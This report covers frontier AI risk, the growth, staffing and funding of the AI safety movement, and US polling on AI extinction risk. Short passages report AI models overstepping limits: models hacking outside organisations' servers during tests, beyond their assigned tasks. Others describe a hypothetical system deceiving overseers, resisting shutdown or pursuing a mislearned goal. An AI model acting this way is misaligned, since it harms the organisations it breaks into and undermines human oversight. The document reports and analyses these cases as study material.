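# Why the AI Safety Movement Is Still Small, and How Public and Government Understanding of Frontier AI Risk Compare

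## What is frontier AI risk, and who belongs to the AI safety movement?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, along with those that companies are about to build. Current examples, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier AI risk is the possibility of very large harm from such systems, either because people lose control of them or because someone deliberately misuses them. The AI safety movement consists of the people and organisations working to reduce that risk, including funders and campaigners. Its ideas go back to mathematicians of the 1950s and its first institutes to the 2000s, but it reached a wide public only in 2023.

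In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), Chinese and international experts define frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. A system that counted as frontier in 2023 is ordinary by the end of 2026, so a person who told a pollster three years ago that "advanced AI" was frightening had different systems in mind from the ones people use now.

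### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, this could happen only if the systems were able to undermine human oversight, were inclined to do so, and people deployed them with enough access and permissions to do serious damage.

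The propensity is the least intuitive part, since hardly anyone sets out to build a disobedient machine, but it can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Reaching the coin and reaching the place had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to reach the place. That error was harmless in a game, but the fear is that a far more capable system could acquire a wrong goal in the same way, then deceive its overseers or resist shutdown to keep pursuing it.

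In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, one of them still in internal testing, had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Within days, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Veiga (2026) describes both episodes in the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* and reports that, according to some observers, people had disabled some of the guardrails. Neither company fully lost control, since both could investigate and publish what had happened, but the models did go beyond their assigned tasks.

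Misuse can cause harm even when an AI does what its users want. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. Veiga gives a catastrophic example, in which a criminal uses AI to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

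Experts have no agreed estimate of how likely a catastrophe is by either route. Some think human extinction from loss of control is plausible, while others argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concluded that AI systems at that time could not cause a loss of control, partly because AI agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. But the length of tasks that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, so a year-old judgement is weak reassurance about the systems of late 2026.

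When people say that AI worries them, they often mean present harms rather than frontier AI risk. These harms include biased decisions about loans or job applicants, scams, fake sexual images and lost jobs. The evidence for them is uneven. Scams and fake images are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. Evidence up to the end of 2025 showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

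Frontier AI risk differs from these harms partly in scale. Cheating a pensioner with a cloned voice and designing a pathogen with AI are both misuse, but only the pathogen threatens harm that is vast and hard to reverse. The same people can worry about both kinds of harm. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that job loss and similar troubles are what people feel right now, and adds, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet" (the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films).

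Researchers have kept AI safety and AI ethics further apart. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety to arguments about human extinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. AI ethics grew out of an older tradition of studying how algorithms affect society, and gained momentum when systems already in use began to cause visible harm. Some people in the two fields work together, while others ignore or attack each other.

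### Who counts as a member

The movement includes several groups that do different work. Technical researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended, work out what happens inside them, and test them for dangerous abilities. Policy specialists draft rules and advise officials. Funders pay for much of this. In one early example, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell set out to learn why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. Campaigners, such as members of the activist group PauseAI, protest and lobby, and they often disagree with the researchers about strategy. Sympathisers share the worry but take no organised action. They are potential recruits, and counting them as members would make the movement look very large.

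A looser definition of the movement is based on shared culture. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that shares moral ideas as well as a research topic. The main ideas are effective altruism, the attempt to do the most good by careful calculation, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold the community together, and its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. This description fits the researchers and funders well, but it is a poor fit for someone like a parent who joined a protest after reading a newspaper article.

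Who belongs to the AI safety movement depends heavily on how it is defined. Dana, an invented person, checks hospital software for racial bias at a firm in Ohio. She thinks AI could one day kill everyone. She gives $20 a month to a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and she once stood outside an AI company's office with a placard. Whether she is in the movement depends on whether membership is defined by work, beliefs, donations or protest.

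Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety. By that definition, Dana's day job makes her part of the field. They also show that many researchers use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems, which would exclude her job. She does not belong to the community that forms around forums and forecasts, but her $20 donation and her placard make her a member if membership means working, funding or campaigning to reduce frontier AI risk. If she cancelled the donation and stopped campaigning, she would be only a sympathiser, even though her beliefs had not changed. A count of full-time jobs would exclude her in either case.

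Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case for using their wide definition to decide which research to support or whom to invite to a hearing, because it classifies efforts by the harm they might prevent. It is less useful for measuring a movement, since it would count many specialists in privacy and fairness who never chose to work on catastrophe, some of whom regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The narrower test of working on, funding or campaigning about frontier AI risk at least picks out people trying to do the same thing.

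### From Turing to the 2023 statement

In 1951 Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped to found computer science, predicted that machines would eventually take control from humans. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can outdo their makers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could already beat the people who had written them, which refuted the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its maker put in. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so an operator may discover too late that it was time to turn one off. Wiener compared this to the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns. If nobody can interrupt a machine in time, people need to be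 sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want, a challenge researchers now call the alignment problem.

For the next four decades the subject stayed speculative. The statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the start of more rigorous work to the 2000s, when the first dedicated institutes appeared. Yudkowsky and two others founded one of these, the Singularity Institute, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, according to the institute (called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013), Yudkowsky had realised that making such a system share human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research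 to that.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005; it closed in 2024. Much of the argument about loss of control still rests on two of Bostrom's ideas from this period. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very clever system need not have wise or kind aims. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, gather resources and resist interference. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone who tries to prevent it. Burden et al. criticise this reasoning for assuming that an advanced AI would single-mindedly maximise some quantity, since humans, the most generally intelligent beings we know, do not obviously behave that way.

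Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a large readership in 2014, just as neural networks were making rapid progress. The field then gained researchers and funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, started in 2014. In January 2015, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, signed a letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the letter appeared in print as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of OpenAI to the same year, and dates to 2016 the decision by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, to make AI safety one of its focus areas. Although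 *Superintelligence* warned about the risks of AI, Transformer reports that the book was part of the motive for founding OpenAI, one of the firms that now build frontier AI.

After the success of ChatGPT, the warnings became front-page news. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that governments and societies should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", as they do nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. According to the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people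 found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was kept short to open up discussion.

The statement made extinction a respectable subject. It proposed no law, set no deadline and required nothing of anyone, which probably helps explain how the heads of competing AI companies could sign the same text as academics who wanted to restrain them. A signature is weak evidence that someone belongs to the movement. The list also cannot show what share of AI researchers agreed, because those who disagreed did not sign.

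### What a poll can measure

The press release for the statement also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. How far to trust such a figure depends on who answered. In a strictly representative poll, the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, then weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age and education. The pollster can then calculate the error due to chance. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the 95 percent margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3 points either way for 61 percent of 1,000 people, though weighting usually widens it somewhat. In an opt-in survey, people volunteer, often through an online panel that pays them. Weighting can correct for too many graduates but not for too many people who happen to be interested in AI, and the formula no longer strictly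 applies. Careful opt-in polls are still useful, particularly for following change over time with the same wording. Small surveys of elites can reveal how insiders reason. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer put a standard list of questions to AI safety experts, 17 of them by Transformer's count. A percentage of 17 chosen people is weak evidence about experts at large and no evidence about the public.

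Survey questions about AI risk measure quite different things, and a result for one does not establish the others, even with a perfect sample. Awareness means having heard of the risk. Concern means saying, when asked, that it is worrying. Understanding means being able to explain correctly what the risk is, how it could arise and what remains uncertain. Salience is how high the issue ranks among a person's priorities, especially when the question does not mention it. Action means doing something about it, such as giving money, writing to a representative, changing jobs or switching a vote.

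Suppose that Frank, a retired bus driver, becomes aware of AI risk when he hears on the radio that AI might escape human control. He tells a pollster that this worries him very much, but he understands little about it and imagines robots with guns. Then he reads a good book and can explain the coin experiment and why experts disagree. He may even be less worried than before. When another pollster asks him to name the country's most important problem, he says the cost of living, and he has never written to anyone about AI or donated money. Surveys could accurately record Frank as aware, concerned or well informed without any campaign having gained an active supporter.

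The gap also shows in protest turnout. In March 2026, protesters rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, a city with a long tradition of protest and growing hostility to AI companies. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended.

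## How many people work on AI safety, and how fast is the number growing?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most complete attempt to count the people working on frontier AI risk, estimated the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or part-time work that adds up to it, so two academics who each spend half their week on safety count as one FTE.

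### The 2025 count

McAleese searched for organisations using the web and an AI research tool, and also used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an "intuitive guess" at how many people were working on safety.

The first version of the count had 620 technical FTEs and 489 non-technical FTEs in policy, governance and advocacy. A reader then noticed that one organisation appeared twice. The corrected figures are 604 and 500, so the total is still about 1,100.

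More than half of the technical groups have five or fewer full-time-equivalent staff, and five of them have only one. The largest employer is a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical and 25 governance staff.

McAleese estimated that about 400 FTEs worked on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them technical. An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40 percent a year. But the curve that McAleese fitted to the technical groups for 2010 to 2025 rises by only 21 percent a year, which doubles the number about every 3.6 years.

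The 2022 count missed people who were already working in the field, so some of the growth since then comes from better counting. The fitted curve makes growth look slower than it was, because it gives every organisation its present staff from the year it began, which inflates the early years. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the same number as in 2025. The model has about 50 people doing research on catastrophic risk in 2015, but one reader who remembered the field then guessed that there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 to 604 in ten years would be 35 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. The technical field has probably doubled every two to four years, and 3.6 years is towards the slow end of that range.

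A straight line fits the number of non-technical staff over time well, although hiring sped up around 2023. McAleese gives their growth rate as roughly 30 percent a year. This can only be an average, because adding the same number of people each year produces a smaller percentage increase as the total rises.

### How many of them campaign?

McAleese classified nine of the non-technical organisations as "advocacy". Together they have 79 FTEs, about 7 percent of the total and slightly more than the AI Security Institute alone. PauseAI is the largest, with 20, followed by the Future Society with 18, and the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI with 10 each.

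The label is only a rough guide to who campaigns. It covers the AI Futures Project, which is best known for forecasts, and the Future Society, which mostly advises policymakers. If only PauseAI and ControlAI count as full-time campaigners, the figure drops to 30, under 3 percent. However, Encode AI, which lobbies for AI laws, is listed under "governance", and a watchdog and a group that supports whistleblowers have their own labels. The advocacy group Humans First is not in the table.

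Volunteers are the largest gap in the count. Starting from team pages misses most people who write to their representatives in their spare time, and measuring in FTEs would make them look few even if they were all included. Four hundred volunteers who each gave two hours a week would add up to 20 FTEs. The figure of 79 is therefore a fair measure of how little paid work goes into campaigning, but it gives almost no indication of how many people have ever campaigned.

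### What the count misses

Several readers thought the total was too low. One, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, pointed out that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out university researchers who work on making language models reliable but never use the phrase "AI safety". The table listed 10 FTEs at the Berkeley centre, but its own researcher would have said about 18. The same reader noted that many Chinese groups were missing, and the technical list has only one research group in China, at Peking University.

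Another reader pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years had risen between the 2022 and 2025 versions, as if each new search had found people who had already been working on safety for years. If that pattern continued, the true technical figure for 2025 would be 50 to 100 percent higher than McAleese's estimate, or about 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the increase came from switching to a simpler model, not from finding more people. That weakens the reader's argument but doesn't refute it, because McAleese had also added organisations.

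The one objection that would lower the total is that it includes institutes with much broader interests than AI safety. The table lists Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but its research ranges from ethics to the humanities, and a staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to the most advanced AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, listed at 15 FTEs each, are similarly broad. Counting only a quarter of the FTEs at all three would lower the total by about 40.

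The missing company staff easily outweigh that. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column. McAleese counted 105 at the first three and did not list xAI, whose safety team had only two or three people. Most of the difference is at OpenAI, where Olson found about 200 and McAleese 25.

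Some of that gap must come from the definition of safety work. Olson's column also covers errors and harm to users' mental health, so the 373 may well include people who stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice to a teenager. That isn't necessarily work on frontier AI risk. If all 373 did belong in the count, the total for 2025 would rise to almost 1,400, even without the missing academics.

*Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a higher estimate of "a few thousand people" now working on major AI risks. It notes that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power, and it doesn't explain how it reached the figure. It considers 1,100 a likely undercount, for the reason the Berkeley researcher gave. A total of 1,500 to 3,000 would fit all this evidence reasonably well. The field would then be about 1.4 to 2.7 times as large as the usual number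 suggests, but still very small.

### Entry to the field in 2026

As of spring 2026, there was no reliable headcount for the year. At McAleese's growth rates, the field would have about 730 technical and 650 non-technical FTEs by September 2026. The real figures are probably higher, because several organisations have been growing much faster. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, went from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year.

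Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were on course to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's estimate for the entire field. These fellowships are short programmes, often lasting a few months, in which newcomers do a research project under an experienced mentor. Policy fellowships may add several hundred more people.

MATS reports that 80 percent of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety. If that held for every programme, between 1,600 and 2,000 fellows would enter the field in a single year and more than double it. There probably would not be enough jobs for them all, because growth of 21 percent on 604 technical FTEs would add only about 130 posts a year, besides the vacancies left by people who leave.

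That is unlikely. MATS is among the most prestigious programmes, and short or remote ones probably place fewer people. Some fellows are students who return to their degrees, and anyone who does two fellowships in a year may count twice. Others will find university or AI company jobs that McAleese's method would miss. Even so, many of the 2026 fellows will probably not find a full-time safety job soon, unless the number of jobs is growing several times faster than it did up to 2025.

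Many fellowship programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, which makes them harder to enter than an Ivy League university. If all of them were that selective, 2,000 places would mean more than 66,000 applications. The number of applicants would be much smaller, since people apply to several programmes and an online form takes little time to fill in. Still, far more people want to do this work than do it, so a lack of interest among young, technically trained people does not explain why the field is small.

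Yet the organisations complain that they cannot find staff. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Organisations can have many applicants and still be short of staff, because most applicants are junior and most vacancies are for people with experience. New researchers need mentors, who are scarce, so employers look for people who can work without supervision. A first fellowship rarely proves that someone can. People who can run an organisation's finances, hiring and events are also scarce, and the fellowships mainly select for research ability. Hundreds of people may apply for such a post, and none may have both the management experience and the knowledge of the field that the employer wants.

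### Small compared with what?

The four frontier AI companies in Olson's count employed more than 11,000 people, and the 373 safety staff made up 3.4 percent of them. McAleese's full count of 1,100, which includes people inside and outside the companies, would equal a tenth of that workforce.

That ratio may be getting worse. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025, and one of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was rising by 30 to 40 percent a year. If technical safety staff have been growing by 21 percent a year, the ratio of safety researchers to the rest would shrink by 7 to 14 percent a year. If they have been growing by 35 percent, the ratio has hardly changed.

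People also compare AI safety with climate change, but the usual figures are misleading because they cover different kinds of work. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that Britain had 690,900 full-time equivalent (FTE) green jobs in 2023, more than 600 for each FTE in McAleese's worldwide AI safety count. Most green jobs are not in research or campaigning. The total includes people who build wind turbines, insulate houses and handle waste, usually for paying customers. A comparable figure for AI would have to include every engineer who makes a commercial AI product more secure or reliable, and nobody has tried to count them.

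A charity makes a fairer comparison. 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, an American environmental group, has between 3,000 and 4,000 employees. That is roughly 80,000 Hours' high estimate of the number of people worldwide who work on major AI risks. The match is imperfect because many of the charity's employees look after land, but both figures leave out the wider industry.

Whether that is too few depends on the task. One commenter on McAleese's post, using rough figures from ChatGPT, listed large scientific projects that needed only a few thousand people, such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers. But the genome researchers knew what a finished genome would look like, whereas safety researchers do not agree on what would count as success. Another commenter replied that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be a much worse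 mistake than having too many.

### Money has grown faster than staff

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people. It committed $351 million in 2025 and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that lets donors fund projects directly, also covers the other large funders. Its figures are often best guesses from public information.

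| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected for 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | 138 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The totals contain some double counting because a few of these funders give to each other. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because Manifund counts the whole of two funds in Coefficient's public grants list. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain entry, since the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November and its programme also covers subjects such as AI's effect on young people. Without that $250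 million, the 2026 total would be about $1.6 billion, still nearly three times the 2025 figure. The totals exclude what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

Tripling the money in one year will not triple the number of people, because much of it pays for computing power and for salaries that can compete with those at AI companies. Redwood Research, which had 10 FTEs in McAleese's table, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new research organisation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by its own staff time. Money is therefore no longer the main constraint for well-connected research groups, although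 grassroots campaigners are still short of it.

Nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total came from Coefficient, which gets most of its money from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than the couple's foundation.

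The next large donors may be people who own shares in AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away about a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually. That money would be spread across all charitable causes, but 5 percent of it would exceed the total that Manifund's funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

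The estimate depends on what the shares are worth. Suppose an employee of an AI company has promised 10,000 shares to charity. At $100 a share the pledge is worth $1 million, but if the price halves before the charity can sell, it gets $500,000. The OpenAI Foundation faces the same risk, because most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood, which already relied on a $36 million grant from Coefficient and was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. That grant did not come from AI shares, so the example shows a dependence on philanthropy more than a present tie to AI companies. But if new donors who hold AI shares become the main source of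 funding, a fall in those shares could force safety groups to cut staff while the systems they study remain in use. These donors would also be paying for criticism that might lower the value of their own holdings.

Some funders have tried to limit that conflict. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the outcome of the AI policy work it funds.

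## What does the public know and believe about frontier AI risk?

Most Americans say they are worried about frontier AI risk when pollsters ask about it, but far fewer think a catastrophe is likely. It is harder to tell how well they understand the risk, because pollsters mostly ask how people feel about AI and what the government should do, and seldom test what they know.

### How worried are Americans?

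Between 24 and 27 September 2026, Quinnipiac University called random telephone numbers and asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73 percent in the headlines. Another 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent were not concerned at all. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the margin of error as 3.5 points, so even at the low end more than two-thirds of adults were at least somewhat concerned.

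Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Someone badly frightened by both had to pick one or join the 12 percent who gave no opinion, so the result doesn't show that most people are relaxed about loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Misuse could be catastrophic too, though some of the 52 percent may have been thinking of scams or drones rather than engineered diseases.

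The majorities were even larger on policy, with 86 percent supporting a requirement that AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposing it. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, 81 percent chose safety and 14 percent chose innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

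These questions leave out most of what politicians would argue about, such as who would write the standards and what would happen to a company that failed to meet them. The 91 percent who thought it important to establish "guardrails" may have meant very different things by the word, such as parental controls or tests of whether a model would help someone make bioweapons.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in almost the same week. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China,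 according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac also found that 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China. People can want both, but when AP-NORC asked about them on the same scale, many more people rated human control as extremely or very important.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 63 percent of the 5,119 adults the Pew Research Center had surveyed in February thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost exactly AP-NORC's figure. Pew's respondents could also say that they were not sure, and 16 percent did. Some people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow seem to have chosen that option, since only 21 percent gave either of those answers to Pew, compared with 35 percent in the AP-NORC poll. Opinion could also have changed in the seven months between the two surveys.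 Either way, people who think AI is advancing too fast seem fairly firm in that view, more so than people who are content with the pace.

### How wording changes the answer

Max Roser of Our World in Data looked for surveys that asked about AI in different ways and used random samples. He found five, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all of them (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The size of the gap varied a great deal, and much of the variation seems to come from whether people could choose a middle answer.

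The table shows results from four of these pollsters. The Pew and Quinnipiac figures come from Roser. The Gallup figures come from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and the Annenberg figures come from an earlier wave of the Annenberg survey, described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

| Poll in 2026 | Adults asked | Subject of the question | Negative (%) | Equal or mixed (%) | Positive (%) |
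|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good from AI | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 1,330 | Impact on the United States over ten years | 42 | 32 | 17 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55 | not offered | 34 |

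Gallup and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question, so their polls are the most useful to compare. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9 percent said it does more good. Quinnipiac didn't offer that option, and 34 percent expected more good. The positive share was 25 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in Gallup's, while the negative share was 16 points higher, so more of the people in Gallup's middle group seem to lean towards AI than against it. Roser is right that the negative side leads however the pollster asks. But a ratio of negative to positive answers such as Pew's, which was more than five to one, partly reflects how many mild optimists choose the middle when they can. In Quinnipiac's poll the ratio was 1.6 to one. The comparison is rough, since Quinnipiac asked by telephone about people's own daily lives and Gallup asked online about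 AI in general.

The word "concerned" causes a different problem, because a person who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of human extinction could sensibly be very concerned about it. Quinnipiac's question also has two hedges, "could" and "potentially", so it takes very little belief to answer yes. The Argument, an American magazine, instead asked 3,008 registered voters about likelihood between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Voters differ somewhat from adults in general, and the Quinnipiac poll came almost four months later, but most of the 46-point gap probably comes from one poll asking about concern and the other about likelihood.

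In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Critics suspected that earlier questions in the poll had primed people, since one mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens and moved that question to the end. The new poll first asked about human extinction from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes, and put the concern question only to those who had not called extinction by AI impossible. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46 percent.

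So the order of the questions had not produced the concern. But the second poll also suggested that people readily say they are concerned. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Only 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66 percent were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, which is logically inconsistent. Naming a particular cause evidently makes people more likely to say they are concerned about it. Quinnipiac named only AI, so some of its 73 percent may reflect the same effect.

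In the same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation well known among effective altruists, pointed out that "concerned" might mean that people thought extinction probable, thought it would be terrible, or felt anxious about it. It tried to separate these meanings in its own survey of 2,444 adults. When it asked about worry in daily life, 72 percent said they worried about the negative effects of AI only a little or not at all. It asked separately how likely extinction was within set periods. When it asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list, about 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

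| Answer given in April 2023 | Poll | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46 |
| Very or somewhat likely that it will, with no time limit | YouGov | 44 |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22 |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9 |
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4 |

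One person could give several of these answers without contradiction. Suppose Maria thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and nuclear war has a 10 percent chance. She can truthfully say that extinction by AI concerns her, that it is unlikely, and that nuclear war is the more likely cause. She would then belong to both the worried 46 percent that a campaigner might cite and the 96 percent that a sceptic might cite for not putting AI first.

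These figures are dated and should not be taken as public opinion in late 2026. In 2023, only 18 percent of adults told Pew they had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 44 percent by February 2026. The gap between YouGov's 46 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent also should not be read as a 27-point rise. Quinnipiac's phrase, "threaten human survival", is weaker than YouGov's "cause the end of the human race", and YouGov drew its sample from volunteers for an online panel.

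YouGov tested the effect of wording directly on another question, the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause on some AI development. It randomly split 1,000 respondents into three groups. Support was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments for either side, 61 percent when it cited more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. That conclusion is a bit too strong, because with about 330 people in each group, chance alone could produce a 7-point difference between two versions, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Rethink Priorities, which mentioned only "some" technology leaders, included the opposing view and offered a neutral answer, found 51 percent support. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every version.

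How a pollster describes AI may matter more. Rethink Priorities found that 48 percent of Americans expected more good than harm from AI. A few months earlier, a Monmouth University poll had found that only 9 percent did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines. The two polls also offered different sets of answers, so the description cannot explain the whole gap.

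### Do people understand the risk?

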